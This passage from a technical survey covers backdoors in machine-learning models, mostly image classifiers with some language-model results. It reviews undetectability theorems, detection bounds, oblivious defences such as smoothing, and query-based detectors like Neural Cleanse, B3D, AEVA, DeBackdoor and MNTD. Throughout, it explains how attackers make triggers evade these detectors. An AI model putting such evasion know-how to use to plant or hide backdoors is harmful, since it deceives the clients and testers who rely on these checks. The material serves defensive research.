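The secret string of 2,048 bits belongs in the right-hand column. Each failed query rules out only one string. If failures were as informative as in the FAST family, about 2,000 queries would be enough to find the right string among 2²⁰⁴⁸. A patch trigger can also have a huge number of possible patterns, but the service's scores may guide a tester towards the right one, as with the partial yellow square. An attacker who wants cryptographic protection has to remove all such clues.

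### When the tester can see the weights

Giving the tester the model's weights does not guarantee that a backdoor can be found. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a stronger, white-box kind of undetectability, in which a tester with a complete description of the model still cannot tell that it has a backdoor. They achieved this for two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, so repeating the training would expose nothing unless somebody also certified those numbers.

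Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one of the two backdoors using only standard numerical software, and their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference from clean models. However, according to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives the attacker no special power. It is also easy to copy, because a single triggered input reveals the key to anyone who has the original input for comparison.

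Single-layer networks are far simpler than the models companies rent out. In 2024, Kalavasis and co-authors extended the white-box result to a broader class of neural networks and to language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is much too slow for practical use and that even the "clean" models in the comparison have to contain scrambled circuits.

Bogdanov and colleagues' result covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be fixed, random and compress the input, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, which is stronger than being undetectable to efficient tests. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing, and this advantage shrinks as the first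 layer compresses the input more.

The key is more limited than in the loan example. It lets the attacker change an input a great deal while barely changing the output, but it would not let them turn "stop" into "speed limit" whenever they liked. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network's output for an ankle boot was much closer to its output for an altered version of that boot than to its output for another boot. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that attackers could use this to get things past a sensitive system or to plant false matches.

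Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a case closer to the ordinary threat. They start with a trained image classifier, hide a faint signal in its weights and cover the signal with random noise. The trigger makes the classifier assign images to a class the attacker chose. On a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors that use the weights had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of model and data, where 0 is no better than guessing.

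The proof relies on a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. But its "clean" model is a copy of the original classifier with similar noise added, rather than the product of honest training alone. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copy because it gives the same answers as the original. A cautious client doesn't have to accept it, and could reject every model with unexplained noise in its weights, though this would rule out some harmless ones.

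*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another way of hiding backdoors in modern image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this method resisted several defences in experiments. The paper also discusses an earlier type of backdoor for language models that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to the weights. That type is not fully undetectable, because an inspector may still be able to see that the weights contain something strange. This could be enough for a client to reject the model.

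The white-box results cover only particular kinds of model, and the broadest results are impractical or use an unusual definition of "clean", so they don't show that weight access is worthless. Testers with only query access are worse off, because the original theorem applies to any classifier whose inputs are long enough.

### No detector works against every attacker

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a pessimistic conclusion without using cryptography. In their set-up, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a share γ of the N training examples. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must determine whether the attacker replaced any training examples. Random guessing is wrong half the time. A detector has error level α if it is wrong with probability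 at most α whatever the clean data look like and whatever the attacker does, within certain limits.

Pichler and colleagues measure how much the attacker's poisoned examples differ from clean ones by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their limits require a distance of at least 1 − β. If β is 0.001, the distributions of poisoned and clean examples can barely overlap, which seems to favour the detector.

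To prove that detection is impossible, they make the problem easier still. They let the detector see the entire training set and tell it exactly how clean data are distributed. If X is the number of possible training examples, even this well-informed detector can reach error level α only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (βX − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

For large X, the right-hand side is approximately √(βX ln(1/(2α))), so the required training set grows with the square root of the number of possible examples. If that number is infinite, no finite training set is enough, and every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. Pichler and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after a family of results showing that no single method is best for every problem. These are their figures for an error level of 10% and β = 0.001.

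| Data | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 2 million | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 3 × 10¹³ | 100,000 |
| Adult (census records) | about 7 × 10²¹ | 1 billion |
| Handwritten digits in pure black and white | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| LISA (US traffic signs) | 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |

A tester who can only send queries has less information than the detector in the theorem, so the impossibility result applies to that tester too.

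The square root suggests what kind of attack makes the problem so hard. Suppose an attacker secretly selects one in a thousand of the examples that could appear in clean data, and draws every poisoned example from that selection. Each one looks legitimate, and the only clue is that examples repeat sooner than they would in clean data, much as two people in a small group can share a birthday. If there are enough possible examples, no realistic training set will contain a repeat.

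An attack like this would count under Pichler and colleagues' definition even if the resulting model behaved perfectly, because the definition concerns only the training data. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about dangerous backdoors than it appears from the figures in the table. Pichler and colleagues do give a harmful example, but against one kind of detector. In a simple two-class problem with 150 training examples, half of them poisoned, an attacker who knew the detector's statistical test moved the boundary between the classes without being detected.

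There is an exception for data with very few possible values. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with error level α exists whenever

α > 2X exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² ÷ X²)

With ten possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, about 27,000 training examples are enough for an error level of 10%. This guarantee applies to a detector that has the training data and knows the clean distribution, so a client with only query access can't rely on it.

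A simpler option for such a client may be to try every possible input, which is feasible if the service accepts only a short form with about two million combinations of answers. The signature attack also fails here, because two million possibilities amount to only 21 bits of input. The tester would still need a way to know which outputs were right, but a fixed model would have no untested inputs in which to hide a backdoor.

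Pichler and colleagues' last theorem connects backdoors with out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising data that come from a different source than some reference data. Someone with the training set and a supply of clean examples faces essentially this problem. With enough clean examples, a detector can be guaranteed to do almost as well as one given the exact distribution of the poisoned data if and only if the problem is learnable for the kinds of data and attack under consideration. Detection therefore requires some assumption about the data or the attacker, and a tester should tell the client which assumptions its method relies on.

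Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, with no report of the false-alarm rate, which a client needs to interpret an alarm.

### Backdoors the theorems leave out

These results rule out a universal guarantee from queries alone for services with long inputs, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker could build an undetectable backdoor, and Pichler and colleagues prove that for any general-purpose detector, some attack defeats it. Neither proof establishes whether a particular attacker has done this. Pichler and colleagues also say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and in experiments several methods that search for triggers catch well-known attacks.

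There is also a mathematical reason to think that many backdoors lack cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels, or desired responses, of its training examples. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. If training teaches the model this rule, anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model will not learn it either, and the attack fails.

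Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules, each with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the text, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance level when recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. No backdoor in these experiments worked for the attacker without the defender also being able to reconstruct its rule.

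This is good evidence that the signature theorem does not describe ordinary data poisoning, but a client can't turn it directly into a test. Kaneko assumes a defender who has the weights and a representative set of triggered inputs, and finding even one triggered input is the difficult part for a tester with query access. The proof is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or add a check to the provider's software.

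How much a query test can reassure a client therefore depends on the source of the danger. If the client mainly worries that an honest provider unknowingly trained on poisoned public data, there is no known cryptographic barrier to finding the backdoor, and a good test may reduce the risk considerably. If the worry is a hostile provider with the skill to hide a signature check and a way to feed inputs to the client's system, passing a query test should hardly reassure the client. Between these extremes are attackers who could use cryptography but don't. Kaneko's theorem did not cover the edits that Zeng and colleagues made to an agent's weights, yet inspecting the weights still caught most of the edited models.

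### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to prevent it from working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their methods need only query access and require no trust in the model beyond its accuracy, which the client checks on a random sample.

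The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face, but gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three requests has a 15% chance of going wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

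The same trick works on a classifier or scoring model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. For example, a service might predict a financial loss from an applicant's details, where the true loss is close to a linear function of those details. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the inputs. The client can therefore ask about two invented applicants who lie on a straight line with the real one, and extend the line through their predicted losses to estimate the real applicant's loss. This avoids asking about the real applicant, for whom the provider may have prepared a false answer. The client repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

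The client must choose the invented applicants so that each one, taken separately, looks like a random draw from all possible applicants. The service is accurate on almost all random inputs, so both scores are probably right, however the provider has treated the real applicant. The number of queries does not increase with the number of details in the application, and the client needs no labelled examples for the correction itself.

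Errors increase when the client extends the line. In the basic version, to get within δ of the right score for an applicant with n details, the client needs a service accurate to within δ/(20n) on almost all inputs. With ten details and a tolerance of $1,000, those predictions must be accurate to within $5. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a better bound for cases where the noise in the true scores is harmless, and similar results for polynomials. They also give a method for yes-or-no answers that depend on only a few features or follow a shallow decision tree, but it needs some correctly labelled examples.

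These assumptions concern the task, not the provider, which is a great advantage in security, but they are hard to meet. The linear method assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region with no dents or holes, and real loan applicants are not spread this way. The company with the traffic-sign classifier cannot use any of these methods as they stand, because nobody has a simple formula for recognising a stop sign from its pixels. Where a simple formula does exist, a client with enough labelled examples could train its own model instead of using the service.

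The guarantee also depends on the service being a fixed function. A provider that remembers earlier queries could draw a line through each pair of invented applicants and identify the real one where the lines cross. It could then give false scores for the remaining pairs. The client would need separate assurance that the provider answers every query with the same model.

Smoothing makes weaker assumptions about the task. The client adds random noise to an input several times, queries the service with each noisy copy and averages the scores. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in their original paper that a small change to the input then cannot cause a large change in the averaged score. Smoothing takes only a few queries, and a client can check on ordinary data how much it reduces accuracy. It could stop a provider from selling tiny adjustments that turn a refusal into an approval.

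A provider that knows the amount of noise can design a trigger too large for the noise to hide, and adding more noise makes the service less accurate. For the traffic-sign company, noise strong enough to hide a bright yellow square would probably make many signs unreadable too. Smoothing also fails if the provider has targeted a particular person. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector contains a secret blacklist. The supplier can corrupt the answers for every input close to a blacklisted taxpayer's return, so averaging those answers still gives a wrong one.

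## Experiments that search for the trigger

Smoothing would probably not protect the traffic-sign company from a yellow square, so its tester has to search for the square, guided by the model's partial responses to similar patterns. If the search succeeds, the client can check the result by adding the recovered pattern to new photographs and counting how often the service labels them "speed limit".

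Researchers have tried searching for triggers mainly on models that they trained themselves or got from colleagues. Their queries cost nothing and no provider tried to interfere, so their results are closer to a best case than to what a tester would get on a hosted model.

### The smallest change that works

The approach goes back to *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which measures how much of an image has to change to get a given answer. Making a clean classifier call every sign a speed limit takes a large change, because the added pattern has to override the features of stop signs, warning signs and everything else. In a backdoored classifier, the attacker's patch already has this effect on every image, so the smallest sufficient change is no larger than the patch. An attacker who keeps the patch small to avoid notice therefore creates a class that can be reached with an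 unusually small change.

The tester takes each class c in turn and looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

Σ loss(c, f(x')) + λ|m|

Here x' is a clean image with the pattern applied, as in the patch formula, and the sum runs over a set of clean images. The loss is small when the model gives class c a high score. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues let the mask take values between 0 and 1 so that they could use gradients, and adjusted λ during the search so that the model put more than 99% of the images in class c. A service with 43 classes yields 43 candidate triggers.

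One candidate will always be the smallest, even in a clean model, so the tester needs a rule for "abnormally small". Wang and colleagues take the median size and measure how far each candidate is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then gets a score:

anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The rule flags a class if its candidate is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

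Suppose seven classes need changes of 12, 52, 58, 61, 64, 66 and 71 pixels. The median is 61, and the distances from it are 49, 9, 3, 0, 3, 5 and 10. Their median is 5, so the denominator is about 7.4. The 12-pixel class has an index of 6.6 and sets off an alarm, while the 52-pixel class has an index of only 1.2.

An attacker can defeat this rule by using a larger trigger or by backdooring more classes. If the backdoored class needed 50 pixels instead of 12, its index would be 1.5 and the model would pass. The model would also pass if four of the seven classes had backdoors. With sizes of 10, 11, 12, 14, 61, 66 and 71, the median, 14, belongs to a backdoored class, so none of the small values stands out.

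Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In a face model with 1,283 classes, the rule flagged the target class but also 23 clean ones. The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, though they did not always resemble the originals. For one face model, the search found a pattern less than a tenth of the size of the planted trigger, in a different part of the image.

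The experiments also confirmed both weaknesses. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the method missed triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also struggled when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors. Only the outlier rule failed in that case. The search still recovered the right triggers, so a person looking at the candidates might have noticed them. A trigger that works only on stop signs is harder to find because the tester has to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 1,806 searches for 43 classes instead of 43.

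Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. So does TABOR, which Guo and colleagues published the same year and which adds further penalty terms to the objective. Researchers in TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues report on, also used the weights to search for triggers. DeepInspect, another method from 2019, was labelled "black-box", but Dong and colleagues point out that this only means it doesn't need clean images. It still uses the model's gradients, so a client with only query access can't run it.

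### Following the scores

B3D, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2021, minimises the Neural Cleanse objective using only the scores from a soft-label service. Instead of a single mask, it keeps a probability for every pixel. At each step the tester draws 50 random masks from these probabilities, sends the patched images and uses the returned scores to calculate the objective F for each mask. If r is the list of probabilities and mⱼ the j-th mask, the estimated gradient is

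(1/50) Σ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − r)

In a simplified example with only four masks, a pixel might have a probability of 0.5. Two masks cover the pixel and give objectives of 1.0 and 1.4. The other two leave it uncovered and give 2.0 and 2.4. The estimate is (1.0 + 1.4 − 2.0 − 2.4) ÷ 4 = −0.5. It is negative because covering the pixel lowers the objective, so the tester raises the pixel's probability. The tester then uses another 50 draws, with random noise added to the colours, to work out how to adjust the pattern. After many steps, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the pixels with probabilities near 1 form the candidate trigger.

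Dong and colleagues tested B3D on 572 models, 143 clean and 429 with backdoors. It correctly judged 97.5% of the models for small photographs, 100% of those for German traffic signs and 96% of those for larger photographs. On the same three groups, two methods with access to the weights had similar accuracy, with Neural Cleanse at 95%, 100% and 96% and TABOR at 95.5%, 100% and 95%.

Accuracy overstates performance here, because flagging every model would have scored 75%. B3D caught 418 of the 429 backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of the 143 clean ones. If 1% of rented services had backdoors like these, about 41% of alarms would be correct. That estimate is rough because it depends on only two false alarms, and it applies only to small patch triggers like those in the experiment.

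B3D did slightly better than Neural Cleanse despite having less access to the model. On the small photographs, Neural Cleanse flagged eight of 50 clean models and B3D flagged two. Dong and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse sometimes finds a faint mask spread over a large area, whose values add up to a misleadingly small total. B3D's masks either cover a pixel or leave it alone, which avoids most of these errors. The advantage therefore comes from the design of the search, which a tester with the weights could also adopt.

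B3D often identified a backdoored model without isolating the attacker's target class. It flagged additional classes in 33 of the 43 traffic-sign models with a one-pixel trigger. Dong and colleagues also found that a one-pixel trigger often worked in many positions besides the original one, which makes it easier for a tester to find a working trigger.

The search needs a set of clean images, but Dong and colleagues also tried artificial ones. Images that started as random noise were good enough for the small photographs and traffic signs. For the larger photographs, they had to use an image generator. Accuracy hardly changed, at 97.5%, 100% and 95.5%.

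Dong and colleagues do not report the total number of queries. Each step requires 100 evaluations of the objective, and each evaluation covers a batch of images. If a batch contains 32 images and the search takes 1,000 steps, the search requires 3.2 million queries for one class and about 138 million for a service with 43 classes.

Guessing at random can cost even more. Hwang and Seok calculate a number of queries that is enough for a tester who draws candidate triggers at random and tries each one on fresh images. If a share ρ of candidates work, and the tester accepts a probability δ of failure, it needs to try

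L = ln(2/δ) ÷ ρ candidates, on ln(4L/δ) ÷ (2η²) images each

where η is the smallest gap between any candidate's true success rate and the rate that counts as working. With ρ at one in 10,000, δ at 5% and η at 0.1, this comes to about 27 million queries. With ρ at one in a million, it is about 3.6 billion.

### When the service returns only a class

A hard-label service returns only the predicted class, so B3D has no scores to guide its search. *AEVA* works without scores by looking for a small change that makes the model classify an individual image as class c, much like an adversarial example.

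The justification starts from the patch formula. If μ stands for m·t, the patched image is x + μ − m·x. Dropping the last term changes the loss by at most a constant C times the number of pixels in the patch. Therefore

average loss on patched images ≤ average loss on the images xᵢ + μ, plus C × (number of non-zero pixels in μ)

A change μ that uses few pixels and moves the images into class c will therefore also give a low trigger loss. Minimising a count of pixels is impractical, so AEVA replaces the count with the sum of the absolute values in μ:

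minimise Σ loss(c, f(xᵢ + μ)) + λ|μ|

The tester can estimate a gradient from class labels alone. The tester first blends an image with one from class c until the mixture lies on the boundary between two answers, where even tiny changes can flip the answer. The tester then tries many small random changes to the mixture and averages them, reversing the sign of those that don't produce class c. The average points roughly towards class c.

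In a backdoored model, the resulting change tends to be concentrated where the trigger would go. AEVA maps this change for a model with a 4 by 4 pixel trigger. The map for the target class has a sharp peak, while the map for a clean class is much flatter. AEVA proves that this concentration occurs in a linear model and in a simple kernel method as the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

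A single image is not enough, because about 47% of 1,000 maps for backdoored classes had a highest point within the range seen for clean classes. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak over several images, called the global adversarial peak. If the images were independent, the chance that all k peaks look normal would be 0.47ᵏ, or about 1% for six images and 0.05% for ten. The tester adds up these peaks for each target class and applies the MAD rule, this time looking for abnormally large values with a cut-off of 4.

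The assumption of independence is too optimistic. AEVA uses 40 clean images per class, so the formula predicts almost no misses, yet the method correctly handled only 91.7% of backdoored models on the small photographs. Some of these errors were probably extra flags on clean classes, which also counted as failures. But if a backdoor doesn't produce concentrated changes, all 40 images can fail together. Using more images also raises the highest peak for clean classes.

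The full experiment had 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three image collections. AEVA's overall detection accuracy ranged from 86.7%, for ordinary patches on the small photographs, to 100% for some other combinations of attack and collection. The false-alarm rates for the three collections were 4.6%, 2.5% and 0.8%. The traffic-sign company would need 1,720 labelled photographs to have 40 for each of its 43 classes. A tester may manage with fewer, since AEVA still caught most patch backdoors in a 200-class model with images from only eight classes.

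AEVA needs many queries. Each gradient estimate uses 200 random changes, and for each class it tests, AEVA repeats the procedure on 40 images from every other class. At one estimate per image, testing every class takes 720,000 queries for a service with ten classes and 14.4 million for one with 43. The search needs more than one estimate per image, but the AEVA paper does not report a total.

AEVA also fails on large triggers and when about a third of the classes have backdoors. Planting three triggers for the same class cut AEVA's accuracy to 48.3%, although adding up the five highest points instead of using only one raised it back to 88.3%. The researchers consider large triggers impractical because people would notice them, but that is less reassuring for driver-assistance software, where nobody checks each photograph before it is classified.

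### Mapping the decision regions

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also needs only class labels, but it maps the model's decision regions instead of searching for a trigger. Any three images define a plane in the space of possible images, just as three points define a plane in a room. The tester lays a grid of 100 by 100 points over this plane, extending well beyond the three images, then turns each point into an image and asks the service for its class. Colouring the points by class produces the map.

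In backdoored models, the target class often takes up most of the map, in some cases 80% to 90% of it, and surrounds the regions of the three original images. Su and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same shortcut that Neural Cleanse exploits. They measure it with the Rényi entropy of the class shares pᵢ,

H = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) ÷ (1 − α), with α = 10

which is low when one class dominates. Ten classes with equal shares give 2.30, while a map with one class at 85% gives about 0.18. Their other measure is the share of the map occupied by the classes of the three original images, leaving out any class that covers more than half. It, too, is usually lower in backdoored models.

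The tester averages the results over 20 maps, which takes 200,000 queries and 60 clean images regardless of the number of classes. Su and colleagues tried seven attacks on four image collections, with 20 clean models and 140 backdoored ones for each. The second measure had an average AUROC between 0.89 and 0.98, and its worst result for any single attack was 0.75. Neural Cleanse had an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.89.

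A tester who examines one service also has to choose a threshold. Su and colleagues found that a threshold carried over fairly well between model designs trained on the same data. To set that threshold, the tester would still need some models of their own for the client's task. The method gives the client no trigger to try out, so an alarm is harder to confirm.

This method misses some backdoors. A faint pattern blended into the whole image left no unusual regions. Warping made the original images' regions larger than in a clean model, so a tester looking only for small values would miss that backdoor.

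### Re-tests and replacements

The early query methods have done worse in more recent tests. In 2025, Popovic and colleagues ran AEVA and B3D on models whose trigger was a slight warping of the whole image. AEVA did little better than chance, and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits. Both methods look for one pattern that works on every image, whereas warping changes each image differently. Wang, Mei and colleagues had already warned in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that trigger searches assume fixed patterns and miss triggers such as a change of style.

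Popovic and colleagues' own method, DeBackdoor, starts with templates for patches, blended patterns, colour filters and warping. For each template it searches for the settings with the highest attack success rate. The ordinary success rate is a poor guide, because it stays the same until an image changes class. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version:

smoothed success rate = average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λd))

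Here d is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and λ controls how sharply the curve rises. The smoothed rate goes up when part of the yellow square raises the score for "speed limit", even if the service still returns "stop".

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels. It keeps every change that improves the trigger and, early on, many that do not, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre one. DeBackdoor evaluates each class by its own success rate instead of comparing it with the other classes, so it can still detect backdoors when every class has one.

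DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.00 in every test where the trigger was warping or a learned, nearly invisible noise pattern. It also beat all 39 entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition with 2,000 models, including a leading entry that used the weights. In one test with semantic backdoors, which are triggered by scenes such as a ram in a green meadow, it caught every backdoored model, while Neural Cleanse caught none.

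DeBackdoor's results were weaker on traffic-sign models whose trigger works on only one source class. It detected 76% of those with a blended trigger and 74% of those with a colour filter, compared with 33% and 4% for Neural Cleanse. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper instead of running those tests themselves.

The perfect scores also need some qualification. For the warping attack, DeBackdoor searched the same family of warps that the attack used, with grid sizes taken from the original attack paper. A real tester may not have the right template, and Popovic and colleagues compare the method to antivirus software, which can miss new threats. The tester must also choose a cut-off. Popovic and colleagues used 95% for warping. But in traffic-sign models where the noise pattern affected every class, the best triggers found had an average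 smoothed rate of 59.3%, compared with 10.2% in clean models. The AUROC was still perfect, but a tester who kept the 95% cut-off would have passed a typical backdoored model from this group.

Clean models can have effective triggers too. On handwritten digits, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is big enough to redraw the digit, so the search found triggers even in clean models, and the AUROC for patches fell to 0.9. A tester therefore has to limit the size of the patch, which gives an attacker a reason to use a larger one.

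The table compares the five methods. A dash means that none of these experiments provides a result.

| | Neural Cleanse | B3D | AEVA | Model X-ray | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Soft labels | Hard labels | Hard labels | Soft labels |
| Queries | Uses gradients | No total reported; 100 evaluations per step for each class | No total reported; over 720,000 for 10 classes | 200,000 | About 320,000 per class for patches |
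| Clean images | A labelled sample | 500 to 12,630, or artificial ones | 40 per class | 60 | 32 |
| Large triggers | Missed above 19% of a traffic-sign image | – | Missed from about 5% of the image | – | Hard to tell from clean models on digits |
| Many target classes | Struggled above 8 of 43 | Outlier rule can fail | Struggled from about 3 of 10 | AUROC 0.75 when all 10 were targets | AUROC 1.00 when all were targets |
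| Sample-specific triggers (warping) | – | Near chance except on digits | Near chance | Score moved the wrong way | AUROC 1.00 |
| Semantic triggers | Caught none | – | – | – | Caught all in one test |

DeBackdoor's figure comes from 10,000 search steps with 32 images each. For a 43-class service, that is about 13.8 million queries for a single template. If the provider charged $1 per thousand queries and allowed ten a second, the search would cost about $13,800 and take 16 days. Model X-ray would cost $200 and take less than six hours. The tester could run Model X-ray first and pay for a trigger search only if the maps look suspicious, but this approach would miss any backdoor that Model X-ray misses.

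Attackers have also designed backdoors to resist trigger search. Hwang and Seok describe two examples from 2024. GRASP narrows the range of patterns around the trigger that still have an effect, so a search gets less guidance from near misses. BELT trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore inexact copies.

*DF-LoGiT* (2026) tests Neural Cleanse against a more elaborate backdoor in a vision transformer, a type of image model. The trigger combines three small patches that together cover about 1.5% of the picture. Without a size limit, Neural Cleanse produced patterns that covered the whole image and worked for nearly every class, so they were no help in identifying the backdoor. With a limit close to the trigger's real size, it flagged the class "pencil sharpener" with an index of 3.05, above the usual cut-off of 2. But the attacker's target was a different class, and the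 recovered pattern worked on only 0.03% of images. A tester who tried the pattern on new photographs would have dismissed the alarm and passed a backdoored model.

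## Experiments that compare a hosted model with the tester's own models

A tester can also look for a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. The tester trains many reference models (most papers call them shadow models) for the client's task, some with backdoors and some without, and sends the same inputs to all of them. The tester then uses their answers to train another classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell the two kinds apart. Finally, the tester sends the same inputs to the hosted model, and the meta-classifier scores its answers.

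### Thousands of reference models and ten queries

MNTD, short for Meta Neural Trojan Detection, introduced this approach to backdoors in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The tester doesn't know which trigger an attacker would choose, so Xu and colleagues gave each backdoored reference model a different random one. They extended the patch formula to cover faint triggers as well:

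x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

The new quantity α is the trigger's transparency. At α = 0 the formula gives an ordinary patch. At α = 0.9, with a mask that covers the whole image, the pattern shows faintly everywhere. For each backdoored model, Xu and colleagues drew the mask, pattern, transparency and target class at random and poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training examples. Their main experiments used 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean reference models.

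Each model then receives ten inputs. With ten classes and soft labels, the answers form a list of 100 scores, which is all the meta-classifier sees. Ordinary inputs would be a poor choice, because clean and backdoored models agree on most of them. MNTD starts from random noise and adjusts the inputs and the meta-classifier together:

minimise Σ loss(META(fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x₁₀); θ), bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the i-th reference model, bᵢ is 1 if that model has a backdoor and 0 if not, and θ denotes the meta-classifier's weights. The minimisation is over both θ and the inputs x₁ to x₁₀. It requires gradients only from the reference models, whose weights the tester has. The tester only has to query the hosted model ten times.

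Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on 256 clean models per task and 256 backdoored ones per attack. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for handwritten digits, spoken commands and electricity records. For small photographs it was 0.92 with patch triggers and 0.95 with blended ones, and for film reviews it was 0.89. MNTD also detected backdoors unlike those in its reference models. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 when the trigger made the model replace each class with the next one, and about 0.99 when the attacker had retrained a finished model instead of poisoning its original training data.

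The method worked even with weak reference models. Xu and colleagues trained them on 2% of the usual training set, and the clean ones for small photographs were right only 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the models under test. The method was less reliable without examples of backdoored models. A version that used only clean reference models and treated anything unusual as suspect did well on electricity records, but it scored 0.62 on digits with patches and no better than chance on digits with blended triggers.

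### Making the model do a second job

BProm, a method Huang and colleagues first posted in 2024, needs only 20 reference models. The tester trains them on the client's small sample, ten of them clean and ten with a single kind of backdoor. The tester then uses a technique called visual prompting to make every model do a second task without retraining it.

For the traffic-sign service, the second task might be to recognise animals and vehicles. The tester shrinks each new picture, puts it in the middle of an image of the size the service expects, and fills the border with coloured noise that is the same for every picture. The tester keeps adjusting the noise until the model's answers fit the second task as well as possible, so that "stop" might stand for "aeroplane" and "speed limit" for "bird".

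The tester can adjust the frame by following gradients in its own models, but uses a gradient-free search such as CMA-ES for the hosted model. The search draws a batch of random frames, sends the model pictures placed in each frame, and uses the returned scores to choose where to draw the next batch. Once every model has its frame, the tester sends each model the same framed pictures and collects the scores. The meta-classifier is a random forest, here with 10,000 decision trees that vote on whether a list of scores came from a backdoored model.

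Huang and colleagues argue that backdoored models adapt badly to a second task because the attacker's target class borders on every other class, which makes it harder to match the model's classes to new ones. Neural Cleanse exploits the same shortcut between classes. In their experiments with small photographs, accuracy on the second task was 33% for models with one target class, 24% with two and 23% with three. The lower accuracy with more target classes fits this explanation, although the random forest works from the scores and may be using other differences too.

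The table gives BProm's AUROC when the client's sample was 10% of the test collection and every backdoored reference model had a patch trigger. A dash means no result.

| Attack on the tested model | Small photographs | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blended pattern | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |
| Patch optimised for the model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
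| Reduced colour depth | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | – |
| Warping | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | – |
| Patch that varies by image | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Blended, built to evade detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Patch, built to evade detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

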